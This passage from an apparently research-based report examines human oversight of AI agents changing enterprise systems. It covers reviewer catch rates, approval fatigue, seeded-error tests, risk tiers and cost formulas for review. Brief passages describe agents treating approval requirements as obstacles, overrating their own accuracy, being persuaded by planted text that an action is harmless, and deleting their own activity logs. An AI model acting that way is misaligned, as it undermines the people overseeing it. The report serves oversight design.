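One reply, which Green himself makes in some form, is to give people oversight tasks they can do. He would let a trustworthy algorithm handle decisions that need little discretion, and keep untrustworthy algorithms away from decisions that need a lot. In between, he would combine people and algorithms only where research shows the combination helps. At the payments firm, this might mean letting the agent build routine indexes by itself, but having it only gather evidence about the column and leaving that decision to a person.

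The job can also be adapted to suit the reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions with research on what makes work satisfying, and recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a chance to build mastery. Good job design may make reviewers more likely to have good intentions, though it cannot stop a reviewer who has bad ones. An engineer who investigates three risky changes a day probably finds the job more satisfying, and does it better, than one who clicks through three hundred.

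The other reply is to make the institution prove that its oversight works. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency must justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. The agency would first run experiments, including some with the staff who will do the work, and would keep monitoring them afterwards. A company has no electorate to consult, but its managers could demand the same evidence before letting an agent work on live systems. That would also move some accountability from the reviewer to the people who chose the agent.

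Tests of human oversight are rarely both easy to carry out and convincing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments and suggests combining them. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but the oversight may still fail. An experiment can show whether reviewers actually catch errors, but it requires expertise and money, its results may not apply in other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat it. IT departments have an advantage in testing oversight because they can often establish afterwards whether a change was harmful, which is much harder to do for an unfair hiring decision.

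Green argues that even excellent oversight could make a system seem acceptable when nobody should use it, and neither reply fully answers him. PocketOS would still have had a dangerous access token on file even if a highly skilled engineer had been watching the agent.

### When the user is also the overseer

Green wrote before companies had AI agents that act for hours at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the problem worse, because supervising them weakens the abilities people need to do it.

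They first argue that agents give their users two jobs. The engineer who tells the payments agent to fix the slow search wants it fixed, but when the agent asks permission to run its commands, the same engineer is supposed to inspect the plan sceptically. Each request delays the result, and as the requests keep coming, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

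Mitchell and colleagues add that, to judge a request properly, the user might need to follow the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it chose and the results it received. The agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says.

Over time, people may lose the skills that oversight requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare cases that need them. An engineer who has not tuned a database by hand for two years will find it harder to tell when the agent is wrong.

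Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks confident and reads easily, training will favour confident, easy-to-read summaries over ones that prompt a closer look.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users may learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They accept that better tools would help, but say that a clearer screen does not help someone who has been approving requests all day. They add that no one has demonstrated agents aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that safety rules require oversight now.

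Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Decades of research on automation have documented fatigue and misplaced trust. The evidence for lasting damage from AI is much newer and includes users' own reports and a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays, a very different task from reviewing database changes. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

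The conflict between requesting a change and approving it is clear without long-term evidence, and companies already have a remedy in separation of duties. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from the output they approve. An independent reviewer has better incentives than the engineer who wanted the faster search, but usually knows less about the change and will need time and information to catch up.

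### A working definition

For AI-assisted changes to enterprise systems, human oversight is meaningful when all of the following are true:

1. A reviewer can stop, amend or undo the change before it does lasting harm, and the systems involved enforce the reviewer's decision.
2. The reviewer can find out what the change will do, including to people and systems that depend on the one being changed.
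3. The reviewer's workload and hours leave enough time and attention to examine it.
4. The reviewer has good reason to look for faults and nothing to gain from approving a bad change.
5. At least one person both understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for letting it act.
6. The company has evidence that reviewers working under these conditions stop harmful changes.

The fourth item refers to reasons and gains because a company can change incentives but can only guess at intentions. The definition also covers reviewers who supervise a change as it happens or check it afterwards, as long as they can still prevent lasting harm.

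The time, knowledge and independence a reviewer needs depend on the change. For the index, it may be enough for a colleague to check the command and the current load on the database. For the column, the reviewer would have to find out who else might use the old customer reference and whether a usable backup contains it, and the engineer who wanted faster searches should not make the decision.

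## How well do reviewers catch bad changes?

The catch rate, the share of harmful proposed changes that reviewers stop, is the most direct evidence of whether oversight works. In three recent experiments, people who approved or denied an AI agent's actions stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad ones. The rate depended heavily on what the screen showed them, and probably also on how often the agent proposed a bad action. None of the participants was managing their own live system, so a company cannot assume its reviewers would have the same catch rates.

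### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

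Engineers maintaining their own company's database would probably do better than these testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Some testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Their expertise is unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

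Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result when it made auto mode the default for many customers. In auto mode, software, rather than the user, checks each action. The software blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison readily believes this is better than constant prompting, but points out that it still let 11% through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if those reviewers pay much more attention than the testers did.

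People did better in a smaller experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens, which showed different information.

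| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the steps add up to | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

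Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

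The payments agent's request to drop a column poses the same difficulty. The command is ordinary, and nothing in it shows the reason to reject it, which is that a yearly tax report uses the column.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these seven actions. Some of the seven were not obviously harmful. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

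Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules beforehand, and the share of unrequested actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent actions back to them for approval, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they received this way. Participants in every group reported feeling a high degree of control, so a company should not treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they catch bad changes.

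### How users treat permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is part of why Anthropic suspects that many approve permission prompts by reflex. But users might reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with catching dangerous commands.

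Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

As users gain experience, they let AI agents do more without individual approvals, but they also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

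Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures may also reflect who keeps using the product, since users who distrust the agent may quit before their 750th session. Nor does every interruption mean that the user caught a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections only about a third of the time. Other times, they did so because the agent was slow or they already had enough help.

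Smaller studies describe how users handle approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 agent users reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users approving actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

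Some users review riskier actions more closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found scrutiny depended on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, but also on trust in the agent and time pressure. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have approved only out of fatigue.

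### Reviewing code that agents wrote

Agent-written code often has no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person helped review only about 16% of the total. Someone may have read a change without leaving a comment, and companies may have stricter rules than open-source projects.

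In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. However, about 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on the humans'. Counting comments would therefore overstate how much people examined the agents' work.

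There is less evidence about the faults people miss. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study of 14 coding sessions with AI assistants, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that a program for updating profiles trusted the user ID in the incoming request, so anyone could alter another person's profile by changing the ID. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not check security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The study was small and had no comparison group. The profile fault was a missing check, which a reviewer can easily overlook when reading only the code on the screen.

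AI reviewers can find some faults that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected known bugs from open-source projects and asked AI agents to review the changes that introduced them. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code and 64.2% of those discovered only after the merge. A bug counted as found if it appeared among the agent's first five comments. The figures do not measure how many false alarms a person would have to read.

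Agents performed much worse on private code from a large company, where they more often needed to know about the wider project. They also sometimes believed misleading descriptions of a change, as a person might.

Giving people an AI-written review does not necessarily improve their own. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which these reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The developers found more of those problems, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. A company adding an AI reviewer should therefore measure what the person and the tool catch together.

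### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reading a scan is quite unlike reviewing a database change, but in both tasks a person sees a machine's conclusion before reaching their own.

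*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows the right answer. The bias also has several interacting causes, including system design and reviewers' working conditions, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

Reviewers become less vigilant as they review more changes. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

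Reviewers are also more likely to miss a fault if faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this with expert radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

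Harmful changes are also usually rare, as the FCA's sample showed. The effect of rarity may help explain why Hossain's volunteers, who faced an unsafe request half the time, did better than Anthropic's testers, who faced one per session. But the tasks, participants and instructions also differed.

Explanations can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true while a program runs, such as that an account balance is never negative. The programmers judged AI-written assertions accurately 74% of the time when the assertions were correct but only 49% of the time when they were incorrect, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Explanations gave no overall benefit,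 and poor ones reduced the odds of an accurate judgment by about 42% while making programmers more confident.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that explanations placed beside the relevant code made people view an AI reviewer more favourably. It measured trust, which could rise without people finding more faults.

Test results can persuade reviewers in the same way. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But tests can miss effects such as the one on the yearly tax report.

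### Does approval by an outside board help?

In its 2019 survey of software professionals, DORA found that formal approval from outside the team was associated with slower delivery but not with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at software delivery.

The correlation in the survey does not establish that the boards caused the poor performance. A firm may create a board because it has had outages. A bank with old, tightly connected systems may have both a board and slow releases, and would still release slowly without the board. The same people reported both the approval process and the results, so a frustrated engineer might describe both harshly.

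A board could prevent failures without the survey showing it. Suppose that without a board, 10% of changes to risky systems fail and 5% of changes to simple systems fail, and that a board lowers the rate for risky systems to 5%. If only the risky systems have boards, both groups report a 5% failure rate and the boards appear useless. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning some comparable changes to extra approval, or by introducing the board in different teams at different times.

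DORA's later findings on AI have the same limitation. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower delivery stability and 1.5% lower throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. A survey of delivery performance cannot show whether reviewers are missing a larger share of faults or catching the same share of a larger number.

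### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A company can measure its catch rate with seeded errors, which are known faults that it places in the review queue. Real faults are too rare to give a reliable measurement. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 changes that contain 20 defects. A representative sample of 100 would contain two, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A company also doesn't know about missed faults that haven't yet caused visible trouble.

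At the payments firm, a seeding programme could work as follows:

1. Staff collect types of fault from past incidents and near misses. Examples include deleting data that a rare job still uses and granting more access than a task needs.
2. They write requests that look like the agent's usual ones, including its confident summaries.
3. They make sure that a seeded change cannot run even if the reviewer accepts it. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous.
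4. They tell reviewers that the programme exists, but not when a seeded error will appear.
5. They count a catch only if the reviewer stops the change because of the planted fault. Someone who rejects it over a spelling mistake has not found the problem.
6. They tell the reviewer the answer soon afterwards, and also record how many harmless changes reviewers reject.

Suppose the reviewers stop 12 of 20 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but luck has a large effect on such a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible true rates:

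$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 0.6, $n$ is the 20 seeded errors, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If reviewers had caught 60 of 100 errors, it would narrow to about 50% to 69%. Even if they had caught all 20, the true catch rate could still be 84%, which would let through roughly one harmful change in six.

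The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If one reviewer made half of them, the true uncertainty is greater, because that person's habits affect ten results at once.

The catch rate also depends on the mix of faults. If reviewers caught 9 of 10 obvious faults and 3 of 10 subtle ones in a test, the overall rate would be 60%. But if four-fifths of the firm's real faults are subtle, the expected rate is only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The firm should report the two rates separately, which also helps it decide where to focus review time.

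Reviewers who see planted faults every day may become more alert, as the radiologists apparently did when cancer was common, so a short, intensive test may overstate the catch rate in an ordinary week. A permanent programme reduces this problem, and the extra alertness becomes a benefit. But if managers punish individual misses, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar, which should show up as a rise in the number of harmless changes rejected.

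### Why approval rates and review times mislead

A good reviewer and a useless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed changes are harmful. A reviewer who stops 12 of the harmful changes and approves everything else has an approval rate of 98.8%. So does a reviewer who rejects 12 harmless changes and approves all 20 harmful ones. A falling approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be proposing worse changes or the reviewer may be becoming more careful.

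A longer review isn't necessarily more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements didn't indicate that they inspected it in more detail. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

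Spending more time on a change or discussing it more does not clearly indicate a better review. In Hossain's experiment, volunteers who saw only the plain log took longer than those who also saw the combined consequence, and they approved more unsafe requests. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may be taking more care, or the code may need more correction.

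Review times and rejection rates are still useful as warnings. Someone who accepts a 500-line change after four seconds has not read it, and a team that has rejected nothing for a year is worth investigating. The firm can then deliberately add errors to some changes and see whether the reviewers catch them.

### How much can one reviewer handle?

The most familiar workload limits come from ordinary code review. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommends reviewing no more than about 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Cohen's company sold code review software, and the study counted the faults reviewers found but not those they missed. The limits are sensible starting points, but they are not proven thresholds for changes by AI agents.

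A limit on the number of reviews is too crude when some changes take much longer to review than others. At the payments firm, checking an index might take five minutes, while finding out who still uses a column might take 45. A reviewer with three hours could do 36 index checks or four column checks. The firm could instead reserve a fixed number of review hours and estimate how long each type of change needs. Once those hours are full, the firm should make further changes wait, add reviewers, or limit how many requests the agent may submit. Otherwise the reviewer has to keep up by examining each change less carefully.

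Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. A large company could test whether rotation helps by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift. It would need about 100 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. A smaller firm may need years to collect that many, so it should start with short review sessions and lengthen them only if its catch rate doesn't fall.

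## Which changes should wait for a person?

A change should wait for a person when the loss a reviewer is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review and delay. At the payments firm, adding the index could probably go ahead without approval, but dropping the column should wait. Most changes are less clear-cut, so companies sort them into classes and set a rule for each.

### Sorting changes into classes

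Four properties matter most: how likely the change is to do harm, how large the loss would be, how far the harm would reach, and how easily someone could undo it. Reach and ease of undoing both affect the size of the loss, but they are worth asking about separately because engineers can judge them more reliably. For example, any database engineer can see that the command deletes a value for every customer, though nobody at the firm knows how much harm losing the old customer references would do.

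Undoing a change has to include undoing its effects. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a payment program in minutes, but that does not bring back money the faulty version sent to the wrong accounts.

| What happens | Kind of change | Example at the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Harm is unlikely, small, local and quick to undo | Adding an index to a small internal table |
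| Release with notice | Trouble is possible, but someone can undo it in time | Building the phone number index at a quiet hour |
| Approval | The loss could be large or widespread, or is hard to undo | Dropping the customer reference column |
| Prohibition | The agent has no good reason to do it, or the loss would be intolerable | Deleting backups or the agent's own activity log |

A single property of a change can decide its class. Dropping the column will probably do no harm, but it needs approval because the firm might not be able to recover the data. When a request includes changes from different classes, as this one does, the firm should split it or apply the strictest class to all of it.

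Prohibiting an action outright also guards against reviewers' mistakes, since a tired engineer cannot approve something the agent has no way to do. Staff who need the action can do it themselves through the ordinary change process.

### Where published schemes differ

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need human approval. An automated filter removes actions that break company policy before they reach a reviewer, so those actions are treated much like a prohibited class.

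Another page of the same guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter and lets only read-only operations run without approval. A low-risk write needs one reviewer, and deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. Building the index is a low-risk write. It could run without approval under the first page but would need a reviewer under the second, so a firm that follows AWS has to choose between them.

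The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. The report recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, but it sets no fixed tiers. It counts monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review as oversight, alongside approval.

The most cautious scheme is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this rules out letting the payments agent work on a live customer database. But the agencies also call for human approval of system resets and deletions of critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations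 to use agents for riskier tasks.

They sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, whereas AWS's three tiers are based on impact and reversibility. Including likelihood makes the sorting more accurate if the estimates are good, but it also lets people argue that a dangerous action belongs in a lower class because it will probably be fine. Someone could make that argument for dropping the column by citing the payments agent's 90 days of logs.

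*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sending an action to a person if it is high-impact, irreversible, external, low-confidence or novel. Novelty is a useful addition because when an agent does something for the first time, the firm has no record from which to estimate the likelihood of harm.

### When does a review pay?

A simple calculation can help set the boundary between release and approval. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is harmful, $L$ the loss avoided by stopping it, $d$ the catch rate, and $c$ the cost of the review and delay. If the firm releases the change without review, its expected loss is $pL$. If someone reviews it, the firm pays $c$ and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses the harm, so its expected cost is $c + p(1-d)L$. Review is cheaper when

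$$c + p(1-d)L < pL$$

Subtracting $p(1-d)L$ from both sides gives

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for deciding which parts of a scanned document a person should check. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the standard version, in which review is warranted whenever the chance of a fault exceeds $c/L$. This assumes the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only 60% of faults, the threshold is two-thirds higher.

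Reviewers also reject good changes. If they wrongly reject a share $f$ of harmless changes, and each wrong rejection costs $k$, review pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times k$$

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide when its AI code reviewer should report a possible bug. OpenAI weighs the saving from a correct finding against the time a person needs to check it and the damage from a false alarm. It accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

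### A week with 300 changes

Suppose, using invented figures, that the payments agent proposes 300 changes in a week. Reviewers catch 60% of the harmful ones, and each review takes 15 minutes and costs €40, including the cost of delay.

| Class | Changes | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 240 | 0.5% | €500 | €1.50 |
| Medium | 50 | 2% | €20,000 | €240 |
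| Major | 10 | 5% | €1,000,000 | €30,000 |

Reviewing every change takes 75 hours, while reviewing only the medium and major ones takes 15. The other 60 hours would cost €9,600 and prevent an expected €360 of losses.

Those hours could do much more good if spent on major changes. Each major change carries an expected loss of €20,000 even after review, because reviewers miss 40% of the harmful ones. An extra hour of review per major change would cost about €160. If it raised the catch rate to 80%, it would cut the expected loss to €10,000 per change.

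Reviewing minor changes can also make the other reviews worse. If 240 routine requests tired the reviewers enough to lower their catch rate on major changes by one percentage point, the firm would lose €5,000, far more than the €360 it gained.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows that a company can review too much but doesn't establish where that limit is.

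Wrong rejections make little difference in this example unless they are expensive. At a rate of 10%, similar to that of Hossain's volunteers, and a cost of €200 each, they add about €20 to the average cost of a review, and reviewing medium changes still clearly saves money. It stops saving money if a wrong rejection costs more than about €2,000, which is plausible when the rejected change would have closed a security hole.

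The catch rate matters more. If the firm's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, reviewing a medium change would save €54 but cost €60, including the cost of wrong rejections.

With such a poor catch rate, the firm should usually improve the review, or reduce the possible loss by making the change easier to undo, rather than release the changes unreviewed. The formula compares only two options and leaves these out. For example, an engineer could rename the column instead of dropping it. Any program that still needed the column would fail visibly, and someone could restore the old name within minutes. The firm could then delete the data after the next yearly tax report.

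### Weak estimates and rare disasters

The firm will know $c$ fairly well and can measure $d$ with seeded errors, but $p$ and $L$ are often little more than guesses. People may also disagree about which actions are risky. When Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions, the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but the firm should still write down examples for each class instead of relying on words like "low-risk".

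Rough estimates are enough when the decision is not close. In the example, a minor change would be worth reviewing only if it had a 13% chance of harm or an average loss above €13,000. The firm can tell without precise figures that most minor changes fall well below those levels.

Rare disasters are easy to miss in averages, however. Suppose one minor change in 10,000 causes a €5 million loss, perhaps because someone misclassified it. That risk alone makes a review worth €300, so the firm should review every minor change. Yet the firm makes only about 12,500 minor changes a year, so there is a 29% chance that a year passes without such a loss. A year without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the minor class was safe.

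Limiting what the agent can do protects systems better than making the estimates more precise. For example, a database account that cannot delete data blocks a request to drop a column even if the request was misclassified. An expected-loss calculation treats a 1% chance of losing €100 million as no worse than a certain loss of €1 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the firm. For losses of that size, the firm should require approval or prohibit the action, whatever the estimated likelihood.

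### Small steps that add up

Sorting changes one at a time can miss harm that several of them cause together. For example, the payments agent might copy customers' phone numbers into a separate table to speed up searches, point the search page at that table, and later make the table update weekly to reduce the load on the database. Each step is small and reversible, but together they would leave staff calling old numbers and would keep the details of customers whose records the firm has deleted.

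The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences, turning minor errors into major problems. The formula above doesn't account for this because it is applied to each change separately.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models the effect by assuming that errors spread through unreviewed actions, so that each additional unreviewed action does more harm on average. When the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, nobody would review anything under the simple rule, but with spreading errors the cheapest policy in the model is to review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on the assumed rate at which errors spread and on the assumption that reviewers catch every error in the actions they review.

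Deciding which changes should wait for a person is harder when several agents work on the same systems. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that safeguards that keep one agent stable do not guarantee that a group of agents will be safe. For example, one agent could shorten how long the firm keeps backups while another deletes data on the assumption that it is still backed up.

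A company can deal with some of this by setting limits on totals. For example, it might let an agent alter 1,000 customer records a day without approval and hold the next change after that, however minor. It can also classify the agent's whole plan before work starts, and have someone regularly compare the live system with the last version a person reviewed. A limit on totals would not have caught the three changes to the phone search, but a reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen a new copy of customer data.

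### Who chooses the class?

The agent should not decide whether its own action needs approval. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) calculates when an agent should act and when it should ask a person. If a mistake costs €20,000 and asking costs €40, the agent should act only when it is at least 99.8% likely to be right. An agent that is right 99% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99.9% will act, with an expected loss of €200 instead of the €40 cost of asking. Expected costs rise as the agent's estimates become more biased in either direction.

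Training may push those estimates the wrong way. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), developers optimise a coding agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. An attacker might also plant text in a log or web page that persuades the agent an action is harmless.

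For this reason, AWS recommends fixed rules based on the type of action and the system it affects. A language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent may also assess the action, but the rules should take precedence. A sensible arrangement would let the agent move its action into a stricter class but never a looser one.

Fixed rules cover only the cases someone thought to include. A rule that flags commands for dropping columns will miss a script that does the same thing under another name. Any change that matches no rule should therefore wait for approval.

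### Can tests or an AI reviewer replace a person?

Automated tests should come first because they are cheap to run and stay consistent however many changes they check. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to agents themselves, has every change pass automated checks before a person sees it. The same order makes sense for changes that agents propose. If tests removed half of the harmful medium changes in the example, a human review of the rest would still save about €120. But the tests would have missed the remaining faults, and people may find them harder to spot too.

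The largest published example of release without human review comes from Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that applies three checks to code changes from AI tools and other automated sources:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain changes, such as those to code covered by financial reporting law.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident.
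3. An AI reviewer reads the code and looks for signs of risk.

Changes that fail any check go to a person. The rest take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Some changes from fixed, pre-approved scripts skip the second and third checks. Code written by people goes through a similar process.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000 of them. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues do not present this comparison as a causal estimate, because the system selects the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents even without review. The comparison is still good evidence that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause problems.

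Which changes need review depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the risk score. Meta gives the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 of 1,000 changes were harmful, the 100 flagged changes would include 12 of them and the other 900 would include eight. If each harmful change cost €20,000, reviewing an unflagged change would still save about €107 on average, well above the €40 cost of the review. If each cost €500, reviewing even a flagged change would save less than the review cost.

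#### AI reviewers

AI reviewers greatly change the calculation because they cost so little. If an AI check cost ten cents and caught 60% of harmful changes, it would save more than it cost even for the minor class, where human review loses money.

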